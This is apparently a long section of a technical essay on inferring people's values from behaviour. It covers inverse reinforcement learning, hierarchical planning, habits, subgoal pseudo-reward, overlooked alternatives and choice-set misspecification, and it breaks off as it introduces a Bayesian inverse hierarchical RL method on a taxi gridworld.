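A finished route or program shows little of the order in which someone worked it out, but eye movements can show more. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026), 34 people studied 33 maps in virtual reality. For each map, they had 15 seconds to plan, then 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals. The map showed three or six possible goal sites, but not which two were real.

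Recordings of people's gaze fit hierarchical planning better than flat planning, in which people search a tree of possible moves. If people planned flat, their gaze should move forwards from the boat towards the goals. Hierarchical planners should look first at goals and subgoals and then fill in the routes between them, perhaps working backwards. In the recordings, people's gaze spread outwards in the first few seconds, was closest to the goal sites in the middle of the planning period, and then moved back towards the start. As they planned, their eyes made shorter jumps and longer pauses, and by the end they were looking close to the route they would take.

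Gordon and colleagues also tested which features of a map best predicted where people looked. The best predictor was based on critical squares, where opening or blocking a passage would most change the distances to the goals. Its average mismatch with people's gaze was 16.5, against 25.8 for a predictor based on the goal sites alone. However, a predictor based on shortest paths, weighted by how many goals are visible from each point, did almost as well, at 17.5. People clearly look at more than the goals, but the evidence that they look for bottlenecks in particular is weaker. A flat planner that searched backwards from the goals might also produce some of the same eye movements. The study supports the first premise but does not test the second, because it did not offer people a choice between a simpler plan and a shorter path.

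### Could a flat planner do the same?

A flat planner that looks only a few steps ahead, or judges distant places by a rule of thumb, might make mistakes that resemble the effects of subgoals. Flat planning could also explain some of the evidence for subgoals. For example, a flat planner with a good sense of the map could choose the bottleneck as a bus stop, and could name it first just because it lies on every route between the map's two halves.

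The nine-station ring is harder to explain this way. The goal was four steps away in one direction and five in the other, and with the map hidden, 68 percent of people set off in the longer direction. A planner that looks three or fewer steps ahead doesn't find the goal in either direction, so it has no reason to prefer one. A planner that looks four or more steps ahead finds the shorter route. Neither prefers the longer route, and adding random error can raise the share who take it to at most half.

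With the map visible, the share was 44 percent, and an inattentive flat planner could produce that figure. People who had practised the same few trips may have stopped looking far ahead, but repetition alone does not explain the detours. Tomov and colleagues also trained a group on fixed trips that divided the ring in a helpful way, with the same total number of practice trips. That group did as well as the people who had practised only random trips, and significantly better than the group with the unhelpful division, so the location of the boundaries mattered.

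Results from the sphere game are similar. When two spheres are left, a planner that considers only the next sphere goes to the closest one, and so does a planner that works out the whole trip. Neither would prefer a sphere of the same colour, or change its preference when the colours are scattered. A rule of thumb such as "stay with the group you can see" would fit people's choices, and Simonelli and colleagues acknowledge that automatic visual grouping may explain some of the behaviour they attribute to planning. This matters little to an observer who infers values from the routes, because people take the extra step without valuing anything along the way, whether they plan by groups or merely see in groups.

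The subway response times are also evidence against a flat planner with a short horizon. Such a planner ignores distant stations, so it might well take no longer when more stations remain. But this doesn't explain why people slowed down when more line changes remained.

The most serious rival explanation is that people plan without subgoals, but practised stretches seem shorter to them than they are. Tomov and colleagues tried to rule out simple effects of practice in an experiment with 127 people, where a different division of the ten-station ring should have reversed the direction people chose. By the end of that training, 75 people (59 percent) went the predicted way, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The preference shifted back after the practice trips changed. Even so, the researchers concede that a planner without subgoals, whose distances are distorted by association,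 could reproduce their first five experiments. They think it could not explain the Tower of Hanoi choices or the effect of the points in the gold mines. Those two effects are real but modest, so the case against this explanation is much weaker than the case against limited planning depth.

A planner who misjudges distances would also cause errors in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but to correct them the observer would have to model the planner's beliefs about the map instead of their subgoals.

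People also seem to plan differently depending on the situation. With only nine stations in full view, finding the shorter direction is easy, and 56 percent of the trained group did so. Tomov and colleagues suggest describing such people by a mixture of flat and hierarchical planning. Working out every path is harder in larger environments, such as the network of articles that players search in Wikipedia games. An observer who assumed that everyone always plans hierarchically could make the opposite mistake and look for a special reason why someone took the direct route.

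## Learned skills and the value of reaching a subgoal

A better option may appear while a person is working towards a subgoal. An observer who assumes flat planning treats every step as a fresh choice, so it matters whether people keep choosing while they carry out a learned skill. It also matters whether reaching the subgoal gives them anything besides progress towards the goal.

### Habits that a decision sets off

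The psychologist William James proposed that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose and start habitual sequences of actions. Botvinick and Weinstein present this as an early version of hierarchical planning. Dezfouli and Balleine give the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision starts a habitual sequence of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. The person does not deliberate again until choosing what to order. In the rival flat account, a habit is a single action, and at each step the person either works out what to do or repeats what has been rewarded before.

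Their two-stage task separates these accounts. On each of 270 trials, 15 people pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines. They then pressed one of the same two keys and sometimes won money. On the first press, each key brought up its usual machine 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent.

Suppose someone presses left, gets the red machine, presses right and wins. On the next trial she presses left again but gets the blue machine. If she is running "left, then right" as one unit, she will press right again. She would have no reason to do so if she were choosing afresh, because she can't learn from a win on the red machine which key is good on the blue one.

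People did tend to repeat the second press on the other machine if they had just won and had repeated the first press. A win without a repeated first press had no such effect, so they were not simply carrying over a liking for one key. They also pressed faster when they completed the old sequence than when they broke from it. Dezfouli and Balleine explain the slower presses partly by people stopping a sequence to reconsider. People therefore have a strong tendency to finish a skill they have started, but they can still abandon it partway.

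A model comparison across all trials favoured the hierarchical account with a probability of 0.99. But the sequences were only two presses long, and a second kind of habit, based on past rewards, could have operated alongside them. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes the two accounts of habit as still competing.

If habits store past rewards, an observer can at least infer from a habitual action what used to be rewarding. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports evidence for a kind of habit that grows stronger with repetition, whether or not it brings a reward, so an observer can infer less from it. In the same study, learning a sequence reduced errors and shortened reaction times. This gives some experimental support to Cundy and Filan's assumption that people carry out skills more reliably than they make fresh choices.

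The decision to start a sequence of actions can still depend on its result. Botvinick and Weinstein describe an experiment in which rats learned sequences to get food, and performed them less as soon as they had eaten their fill of it. The finding has more than one interpretation, but it fits the idea that animals evaluate the sequence as a whole.

### Building blocks of a movement

People can act in larger units without long training. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, asked 20 people to move a fingertip from a starting position through two circles on a table and back. The circles were 7 to 11 centimetres wide, so people could cut corners. Each person successfully completed each of six sequences 20 times.

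The researchers compared the paths with two models. In the first, a person plans the whole path as a single movement before starting. In the second, the person plans the path through the two circles as one movement and links the return to it while moving. A sharp first turn goes with a sharp second turn in the first model, whereas the second model allows one turn to be sharp and the other smooth.

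The linked model could reproduce 48 percent of the 120 average paths, one for each combination of person and sequence. The single-movement model could reproduce 9 percent. A model free to use either method could reproduce 69 percent, but still failed on nearly a third of the paths. This comparison favours more flexible models because it measures only what each model is able to produce.

Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel call the single-movement model flat, but in the options framework it is one long skill, not a series of separately chosen small actions. The linked model is two skills in a row. Their study is evidence that people assemble movements from parts. It does not test whether people stay committed to a skill once they start it, because no better alternative appeared while the hand was moving. An observer would also infer the same values from both kinds of path, since both pass through the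 same circles.

### A reward that counts only inside the skill

An option can have an internal reward for reaching its subgoal, also called pseudo-reward. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with making coffee. Adding cream brings the first sip closer but isn't enjoyable in itself. Pseudo-reward lets a person learn to add cream well without having to link each hand movement to the pleasure of drinking.

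Learning of this kind runs on prediction errors, the differences between how well things are going and how well the learner expected them to go:

prediction error = reward + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

A hierarchical learner computes one prediction error for the overall goal and another for the subgoal, using pseudo-reward instead of reward for the subgoal. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues designed a video game that can produce the subgoal error without the overall one. The player steers a truck to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumps to a new place before the truck arrives, but the total distance to the house by way of the package stays the same.

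Suppose the truck is 5 moves from the package and the package is 5 moves from the house. Each arrival is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The truck makes one move, and then the package jumps to a spot 7 moves from the truck and 2 from the house. The total distance is now 9 moves, as expected, so the error for the overall goal is 0.9 × 0.9⁹ − 0.9¹⁰ = 0. The player expected to be 4 moves from the package but is now 7 away, so the error for the subgoal is 0.9 × 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁵ = −0.16. A flat learner should not react to such a jump.

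In nine people, voltage over the middle of the scalp dipped when the package jumped away from the truck, compared with jumps that left both distances unchanged. Earlier studies had found a similar dip after disappointing outcomes. In brain scans of 30 other people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that also responds to disappointments, rose with the added distance to the package. In a further 14, jumps towards the truck activated part of the ventral striatum, a region that responds to unexpectedly good outcomes. This last result is the least secure, because a 2019 study by the same group failed to replicate it.

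A flat learner would show the same brain responses if it valued picking up packages for its own sake. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues gave 22 people a choice between two packages. Someone who valued the pickup itself should have tended to choose the nearer package, after controlling for total distance. Total distance strongly influenced people's choices (average coefficient −7.6), but distance to the package had no detectable effect (−0.16, p = 0.43). An observer would have correctly concluded from these choices that only the delivery mattered, even though people's brains responded to the subgoal.

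### When the subgoal affects the choice

Pseudo-reward sometimes affects choices outside the skill. In *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues (2019) had 20 people choose between two keys to locked boxes. One key opened its box 70 percent of the time, but an open box held money only 30 percent of the time. The two figures were reversed for the other key. Both keys therefore paid out on 21 percent of trials, and an opened box was worth nothing unless it held money.

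People chose the key that opened more boxes 58 percent of the time. Eight of the 20 people clearly preferred it, and none clearly preferred the other key. The preference grew with experience, from 54 percent in the first half to 62 percent in the second. It appeared again in 19 other people who saw arbitrary symbols instead of keys and locks, so an everyday liking for opening locks can't explain it. A wish to know the outcome early can't explain it either, because people learned the outcome immediately when a box stayed locked, and this happened more often with the less popular key.

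The two experiments may have had different results because the delivery players could see all the distances and work out the better trip, while people opening the boxes had to learn from feedback which key was better. An opened lock is feedback that arrives early and looks like success. Pseudo-reward may therefore bias people mostly while they are learning. The bias cost these participants no money, and it isn't known how much they would have given up for it. Perhaps some of them enjoyed getting a box open, in which case the pseudo-reward was a small real reward.

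In a more recent brain study, *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain* (2025), 29 people made decisions that required reaching subgoals in order. The researchers could use activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decode which subgoal a person was pursuing, and this signal persisted over time. The study appears to be an earlier version of one that Grossman and colleagues published in *Neuron* in 2026, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Liang and Klein-Flügge (2026), in *When breaking down helps you move forward*, summarise the published study as showing that people structure their behaviour hierarchically when they pursue goals. Aenugu (2026), in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior*, also studied 29 people and found prediction errors for goals and for subgoals in separate brain systems.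 The system for subgoals included the anterior cingulate cortex, as in the delivery game. These findings strengthen the case that people represent subgoals, but people can represent a subgoal without valuing it.

### Staying with a goal for too long

People also stick with whole goals when they would do better to switch. Holton, Grohn and colleagues studied this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024). On each trial, each of the 30 players saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and added one kind to a net. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant throwing away the catch so far. Only full nets earned a reward, and the number of trials was fixed.

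A player might have a net that holds 20 animals and already contains 8 crabs. Crabs now come 2 at a time and octopuses 5 at a time. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crabs takes 6 more trials, while starting again with octopuses takes 4. If she stays with crabs, an observer who assumes flat planning would conclude that she likes crabs, or likes finishing what she starts, enough to wait two extra trials.

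In the real game the offers drifted and sometimes jumped, so Holton and colleagues compared players with a model that simulated possible futures and chose whatever would fill a net soonest on average. The model predicted people's choices better than simple rules did, but people abandoned their goals less readily than the model did, especially when a net was nearly full.

This could be a real preference. Many people dislike waste or enjoy completing things, and an observer who ascribed such a taste to them would be right. But one detail of the results suggests that people also pay less attention to the alternatives as the net fills. In the experiment, better offers elsewhere and losses on the current goal both had less influence as the net filled, but the influence of the offers weakened more. A taste for finishing doesn't explain this difference. It adds a bonus to the value of staying, and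 the bonus may grow as the net fills, but under the Boltzmann rule only the difference in value between staying and leaving matters. A better offer should therefore still affect the choice as much as an equally large loss on the current goal.

A separate test of attention supports this explanation. Between decisions, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed on the screen, and players reported where each had appeared. They were faster and more accurate at locating the kind they were collecting, although they knew their answers did not affect the game. Players with a larger advantage in accuracy also persisted more (r = 0.50).

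Holton and colleagues then tested 23 patients with brain damage. The five with damage in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex persisted less and filled their nets in fewer trials than the other patients. This shows that persistence slowed people down in the game, but not whether they persisted because they liked to finish, since the damage could have removed either a taste for finishing or a narrow focus. Most likely, commitment explains part of the persistence, and some people also like to finish.

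Aenugu's participants could switch freely between goals, and whether they kept to one depended on its "momentum", a combination of how much progress they had made and how fast. Like following a familiar route, this dependence on momentum breaks the stationarity assumption of Bayesian IRL, unless the observer includes the speed of past progress in the state.

### What an observer would see

When a person commits to a plan, an observer who assumes flat planning can mistake one decision for many. Suppose a woman walking her usual route passes five taxi ranks and doesn't reconsider at any of them, although taking a taxi would be better for her by 1 each time. A flat planner with β = 1 would walk past any one rank with probability 0.27 and past all five with probability 0.0014. Under a false reward function that makes walking better by 1 at each rank, the same planner would pass all five with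 probability 0.21. The observer would therefore take this single walk as evidence favouring the false reward function by about 150 to 1.

The fishing game suggests that the same woman would notice a closed road sooner than a cheap taxi. Her values would look inconsistent to a flat observer, because she responds to a loss on her own route but not to an equal gain elsewhere. Fitting a lower β would not explain the difference, because it weakens both responses equally.

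Reaching the same subgoal repeatedly often doesn't distort the inference, as when a delivery driver has to collect the package anyway. The boxes are different because people had another way to earn the same money. With equal pay, the Boltzmann rule predicts an even split at every β, so noise can't explain the 58 percent. A flat observer has to assign a value to the open box itself. If a coin is worth 1 and β is 1, the inferred value of an open box is 0.8, nearly as much as the coin. An assistant that acted on this estimate would choose to give people a key that always opens empty boxes over either of the keys that sometimes pay.

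## Alternatives the person never considered

In the box task, the researchers knew that each person was choosing between two keys. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees only what someone did and has to guess what else they might have done. Standard IRL assumes that the person considered every physically possible action and rejected all but one. If a good alternative never occurred to the person, the observer will wrongly conclude that they preferred what they did.

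In Cundy and Filan's city example, someone who has always got around by walking and taking taxis may not think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be the fastest way and she could easily do it. An algorithm should not conclude from her taxi rides that she likes sitting in taxis.

People often overlook useful actions. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites an experiment by Gettys and colleagues, in which individual students came up with only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. It concludes that people quickly think of a few good candidates with the help of cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action is. These estimates take little effort to use, but they favour what has generally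 worked over what would work best today. People will therefore tend to think of a well-practised skill and may miss an unfamiliar alternative.

### Taxi rides and a forgotten bicycle

Suppose that crossing the city on foot is worth −6 to a woman, going by taxi −4 and cycling −2. She thinks only of walking and taking a taxi, and she chooses between them by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She takes the taxi with probability

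exp(−4) / [ exp(−4) + exp(−6) ] = 0.88

An observer knows β and the three values, but not whether she also enjoys taxis for their own sake. The true hypothesis is that she doesn't. The other is that she does, which would add 4 to the value of a taxi ride and raise it to 0. The table shows the probability of a taxi ride under each hypothesis, first for an observer who assumes she considered all three alternatives, and then for one who knows she considered two.

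| Assumed choice set | No liking for taxis (true) | Enjoys taxis by 4 (false) | Odds for the false hypothesis after one ride | After five rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, taxi, bicycle | 0.117 | 0.879 | 7.5 to 1 | 23,600 to 1 |
| Walk, taxi | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.13 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

These odds are for an observer who started out undecided. But even an observer who at first thought the liking was a thousand times less likely than its absence would favour it by about 24 to 1 after five rides. The figure of 4 is also close to what this observer would estimate from the data, since a flat planner with all three alternatives would take taxis 88 percent of the time if the liking were 4.02.

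After five rides, the second observer also slightly favours the wrong conclusion, because an unbroken run of taxis looks a little like a strong preference. Seeing her walk corrects this. A single walk favours the truth by 48 to 1 for the second observer, but by only 7.3 to 1 for the first, and she takes more than seven taxis for every walk.

The evidence from rides and walks can be averaged by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in units called nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the first observer, a ride gives 2.01 nats towards the false hypothesis and a walk gives 1.99 towards the true one, so the average per trip is

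0.881 × 2.01 − 0.119 × 1.99 = 1.54 nats towards the false hypothesis.

For the second observer, a ride gives 0.124 nats towards the false hypothesis and a walk gives 3.88 towards the true one:

0.119 × 3.88 − 0.881 × 0.124 = 0.35 nats towards the true hypothesis.

More data therefore helps the second observer and makes the first more confidently wrong.

The first observer might try to explain the rides with a different β. However, at any β above 0, a flat planner with her real values would cycle more often than take taxis, and she never cycles. With the true reward function, the best fit is therefore β = 0, which treats her choices as pure chance. Each alternative then has probability 1/3, and the average log-likelihood is −1.10 per trip. With the false reward function, the best β is about 0.51 and the average is −0.71, so ten trips would still favour the false hypothesis by about 50 to 1.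 With the true reward function and the right choice set, the average is −0.37, because she chooses quite reliably between the two alternatives she has in mind.

An assistant that believed she loved taxis would keep ordering them, although each bicycle trip would be better for her by 2. If the observer didn't know what cycling was worth to her, the same oversight could look like a hatred of bicycles instead. Since she never cycles, the lower the assumed value of the bicycle, the better the first observer's model fits, without limit. With the right choice set, her trips would give no evidence of the bicycle's value, and the observer would have to learn it from some other source.

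### The same error with real shoppers

An experiment with real purchases shows how large this error can be. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) had 149 Yale University students make 50 choices each among ten goods from the campus bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the goods, at random prices. One of the 50 choices counted, and the student received that item and whatever remained of $25 after its price was deducted. The researchers made a good more likely to appear when its price was higher, as a shop might display its most profitable products prominently.

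The researchers then analysed the 7,450 choices as if every student had considered all ten goods. On this assumption, each extra dollar seemed to lower a good's value by 0.054. When they included only the goods actually shown on screen, the figure was 0.173, more than three times as high. Expensive goods had appeared more often, so students had bought them more often, and the first analysis therefore understated how much price mattered to them. In that analysis, one rarely shown product also came out 1.41 below the reference product, when students in fact valued it 0.37 above.

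The missing goods weren't on the screen, so these students had not overlooked them. But an observer who sees only the purchases makes the same mistake whether an option was overlooked or never shown, by counting it as rejected.

### Which mismatches do harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts and dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

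They sort such mismatches by two properties, labelled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best alternative in the two sets was open to the person, and B if it was only in the robot's set. The number is 1 if the robot's set lies inside the person's, 2 if it contains the person's, and 3 if the two only partly overlap. There is no class B1, because a set inside the person's can't include anything the person lacks. The robot's set always contains what the person did, since otherwise the robot would notice the mistake at once.

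To compare the classes, the researchers simulated people and robots on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. A path's value depended on how much lava it crossed, how long it took and whether it reached a goal. The robot was given the value of the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and time. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets, each with the person's true set and a wrong one. The person demonstrated the best path in her true set, and the robot inferred a reward function from it twice, once assuming each set. Regret is the reward the robot lost by planning with the inference from the wrong set instead of the true one. It is negative if the wrong set led to a better plan.

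| Class | Was the best alternative open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Inside the person's | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Contains the person's | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlaps | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Contains the person's | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlaps | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to how well the robot did. The averages differ because of a few very bad cases. The highest regret was 1.64 in class B2 and 24.7 in class B3.

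The taxi example shows why B3 is so much worse. The forgotten bicycle belongs to class B2, because the best alternative is missing from the woman's choice set and the observer's set contains everything in hers. Suppose the observer considers the hypothesis that all her values are reversed, so that walking is worth +6, a taxi +4 and a bicycle +2. If the observer assumes she chose among all three, the taxi ranks second under both the true and the reversed values. A taxi ride then has probability 0.117 under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence for either.

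Suppose the observer leaves out walking and assumes she chose between the taxi and the bicycle. This is a B3 mismatch, and the taxi is now the worst alternative in the observer's set. A taxi ride has probability 0.12 under her true values and 0.88 under the reversed values, so each one favours the reversed values by 7.4 to 1. In class B2, the observer's set includes everything the person turned down, which gives some protection against concluding that she wanted the worst alternative.

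Class B2 can still cause serious errors when the person's choice set is systematically limited. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's demonstration was long and crossed lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions about what she valued. Regret was 0.666, about three times the average for class B2.

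We can infer little about the taxi rider from the low average for B2, for two reasons. Each simulated robot learned from a single demonstration, but the rider repeats the same choice, and the first observer's error grows with every trip. The choice sets were also mostly random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. People don't forget alternatives at random if what comes to mind depends on what has worked before.

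Freedman and colleagues proved that some mismatches between the person's choice set and the one the robot assumes do no harm on average. This happens when every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, and the person would make the same choice from either set. If the robot loses some reward by assuming the second set when the first is right, it gains exactly that amount in the swapped case. The expected regret is therefore zero, which is why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

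Neither condition holds for the bicycle. The woman would usually cycle if she thought of it, so the two choice sets lead to different behaviour. An observer who always assumes people consider every option errs in only one direction, by including options they never considered.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst class less likely. This is good advice when the alternatives the person overlooked are poor ones. If the woman had forgotten about a rickshaw worth −8, rather than a bicycle worth −2, an observer who included the rickshaw would get odds of 2.0 to 1 from five rides, compared with 1.9 to 1 for an observer with the right choice set. The odds are close because she would have rejected the rickshaw if she had considered it. The advice doesn't help when the overlooked alternatives are better than the one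 she chose, and standard IRL already follows it as far as possible.

### Inferring what someone noticed

Economists have tried to work out from choices alone what a person considered. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that a person always picks the best of the alternatives she notices. Their only other assumption is that removing an alternative she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This would hold for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, as long as removing later results doesn't change that page.

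Suppose she chooses x, but chooses something else once y is removed. Her preferences are the same, so the set of things she noticed must have changed. By assumption, removing y could change that set only if she had noticed y. She was therefore aware of y when she chose x, which means that she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues proved that these comparisons, and those that follow from chaining them together, are all that can be inferred about her preferences under this assumption.

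Their supermarket example shows how this can correct a wrong conclusion. A shopper visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. She likes product t best, then x, then z, then y. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them. It never puts x next to y, because both come in big boxes, and it puts t in the first aisle only if space is left over.

1. With all four products in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and she buys z.
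2. When y sells out, x takes its place, and she buys x.
3. When z sells out as well, the aisle holds x and t, and she buys t.

In the second step, her choice changed because an unchosen product, y, was gone. So she had noticed y and preferred z to it. By the same argument, the third step shows that she prefers x to z, and therefore x to y. An observer who assumed she had noticed every product would wrongly conclude that she prefers y to x, because she never buys x while the shop has y, and she buys y when x and y are the only products in stock.

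The method reveals much less about the taxi rider. Suppose that, as the method assumes, she always takes the best alternative she has in mind. She takes a taxi whenever there is one, and otherwise she walks, whether or not a bicycle is available. Taking the bicycle away never changes her choice, so the observer can't conclude that she considered it, which avoids the false inference about taxis. But removing the chance to walk doesn't change her choice of the taxi either, so the observer can't even infer that she prefers taxis to walking. Habits produce fully consistent choices like these, and Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the method reveals nothing from such choices, because they could come entirely from preference or entirely from inattention.

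Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, measured how much less choices reveal about preferences when people may not have considered every option. They used data from 113 students in Japan who had each made 20 choices among ten plans for receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. If the students had considered every available plan, their choices would reveal about 63 percent of the 45 possible comparisons between plans. Under each of the four models of limited attention that the researchers tested, including the one by Masatlioglu and colleagues, the choices revealed no more than 2 percent on average. About a third of the students had chosen consistently, so their choices revealed nothing about their preferences under these models.

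The share rose to about 20 percent when Freer and Nosratabadi added the assumption that people always consider at least two alternatives, which Masatlioglu and colleagues also suggest. This assumption would bring back the original error for the taxi rider. When only a taxi and a bicycle are available, she thinks only of the taxi, but an observer who assumes she considered both will conclude that she prefers the taxi to the bicycle.

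Some restriction on attention is necessary, though. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (Cheung, Lin and Sheu, 2026) includes a short proof that unrestricted inattention can explain any choices under any preferences. If the woman thought only of taxis on 88 percent of her trips and only of walking on the other 12 percent, she would behave the same way whatever she preferred. Pooling data from many people doesn't remove the problem. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that a population of fully attentive shoppers with varied tastes can be indistinguishable from one whose members have the same preferences but different price thresholds for paying attention.

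Price changes can help show which options people considered. If people consider every option, standard models of choice imply that someone is as likely to leave her insurance plan when its price rises by $100 as when the price of every other plan falls by $100. A customer who never looks at the other plans may respond to the first change but not to the second. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl proved that, for two common kinds of inattention, such asymmetries are enough to recover both what people consider and what they prefer. In the bookstore experiment, they estimated the effect of a dollar without using data on what had been on the screens. They got −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the statistical technique, both close to the −0.173 they got using the actual screens.

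They then applied the approach to Medicare drug insurance in the United States, where more than 90 percent of people keep their plan from year to year. A model that assumes full attention can explain this only if people find switching very burdensome, and it predicts that they would opt out if the government moved them to cheaper plans. After allowing for inattention, the researchers estimated that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits. People did find it hard to get used to a new plan, so their inertia partly reflected a real preference as well as a failure to consider other plans.

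This approach needs prices or other features that vary, and it attributes every asymmetry to inattention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl warn that asymmetries could have other causes. Commitment to a goal may be one, since the players of the fishing game also responded more to losses on their current goal than to better offers elsewhere.

An observer who can talk to the taxi rider could mention the bicycle. Freedman and colleagues similarly propose that a robot should check its assumed choice set with the person. If the rider considers all three alternatives after the reminder, she will cycle with probability 0.87 under her true values and 0.12 if she enjoys taxis by 4. One bicycle trip would then favour her true values over the enjoyment of taxis by 7.3 to 1.

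If she keeps taking taxis, the result is harder to interpret because she may have ignored the reminder. Cheung and colleagues show how to limit this explanation when the observer knows how often a person has been shown an alternative. Suppose an app shows her the bicycle before every trip, and she cycles on 20 percent of them. In their model, people always choose the best alternative they consider, so if cycling is best for her, the app made her consider it on at most 20 percent of trips. The observer still has to decide whether such a low figure is plausible, or whether she considered the bicycle more often and didn't want it.

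## Inferring values from a driver who uses habitual routes

The taxi rider misled the observer because a good alternative never occurred to her. A driver can also mislead an observer by regularly taking a longer route that she knows well, because the streets along it then look like places she wants to drive through. Cundy and Filan studied this error with a simulated taxi driver and proposed a method that avoids it by treating each familiar route as a single choice.

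### A city of 25 cells

The simulated city comes from Dietterich's work on hierarchical planning. It is a 5 by 5 grid with four landmarks, called R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to a landmark picked at random. The driver starts in a random cell and has six actions: moving north, east, south or west, picking the passenger up, and putting the passenger down. A state consists of the driver's cell (25 possibilities), the passenger's position (5, since the passenger is either at one of the four landmarks or in the taxi) and the destination (4), which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

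The driver loses 1 point for each move, even if it only runs the taxi into a wall, and 10 points for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. A successful delivery earns 20 points and ends the trip.

Cundy and Filan then had the observer infer which cells cost the driver nothing to enter. There are up to five of these cells, and they might cost nothing because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. The observer knows all the other costs. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million possible reward functions, which is the number of ordered lists of up to five different cells. The order makes no difference to the driver, so only 68,406 of these reward functions are distinct.

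In earlier work with this city, the driver's skills usually led straight to the landmarks, so they formed exact parts of the best route. Cundy and Filan gave their driver useful but less exact skills, which end next to a landmark. For example, she might know the way to her workplace, which is one cell east of B. When a passenger wants to go to B, she drives to work and then one cell west.

### How a habit turns into pleasant streets

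Going to B by way of her workplace takes the driver two more moves than going directly, unless she is already coming from that side. If she habitually makes this detour, a flat observer can explain it only by the free cells. The two routes would be equally good if the long route had two free cells that the direct route misses, and the long route would be better if it had three. The observer will therefore conclude that some streets on the way to her workplace are pleasant, although she doesn't care about them.

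Reward functions fitted to real drivers also reflect things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a street as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that the fitted model corrected this error by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. The correction was useful for suggesting routes, but the reward doesn't show that people in Nottingham like driving through gates. The researchers expected their model to learn some other rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences. They had removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, but a habitual detour of two or three streets would easily pass such a filter.

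Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, discuss a similar problem with a commuter who avoids a toll road. The reason could be the price, a deadline at a child's school, no access to a vehicle, incomplete information, congestion, or a gap in the GPS record. An unrestricted reward function can fit the behaviour whichever of these explanations is true, and habit would be another possibility.

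### The driver's choices and the observer's view of them

Cundy and Filan call their method Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning (BIHRL). It works like Bayesian IRL but has a different model of how the driver acts:

1. The driver has an option set ω, which contains all the single actions and some longer skills.
2. Whenever no skill is running, she chooses among the options by the Boltzmann rule with parameter β. The Q-value of each option allows for the mistakes she will make later on.
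3. A skill runs until it stops. It either follows a fixed policy or selects its actions by a Boltzmann rule with a higher β, so she carries it out more reliably than she chose it.
4. The observer sees her states and actions, but not which options they belonged to.

The fourth point makes the inference harder. Three moves towards her workplace could be three separate decisions, the result of one decision to drive to work, or one separate move followed by the skill. The observer has to consider every way of cutting the trip into options and add up their probabilities:

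P(actions | R, β, ω) = Σ over cuts c of [ P(actions | c) × Π over options k in c of P(oₖ | sₖ) ]

P(oₖ | sₖ) = exp(β Q(sₖ, oₖ)) / Σ over o′ in ω of exp(β Q(sₖ, o′))

Here sₖ is the state in which the driver chose option oₖ. The factor P(actions | c) is the probability that these options, once chosen, would produce exactly the observed actions. It equals 1 if the options follow fixed routes in a city where every move has only one possible result. If ω contains only single actions, there is only one way to divide the trip into options, and the formula becomes the ordinary flat likelihood.

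### Cutting up a four-move trip

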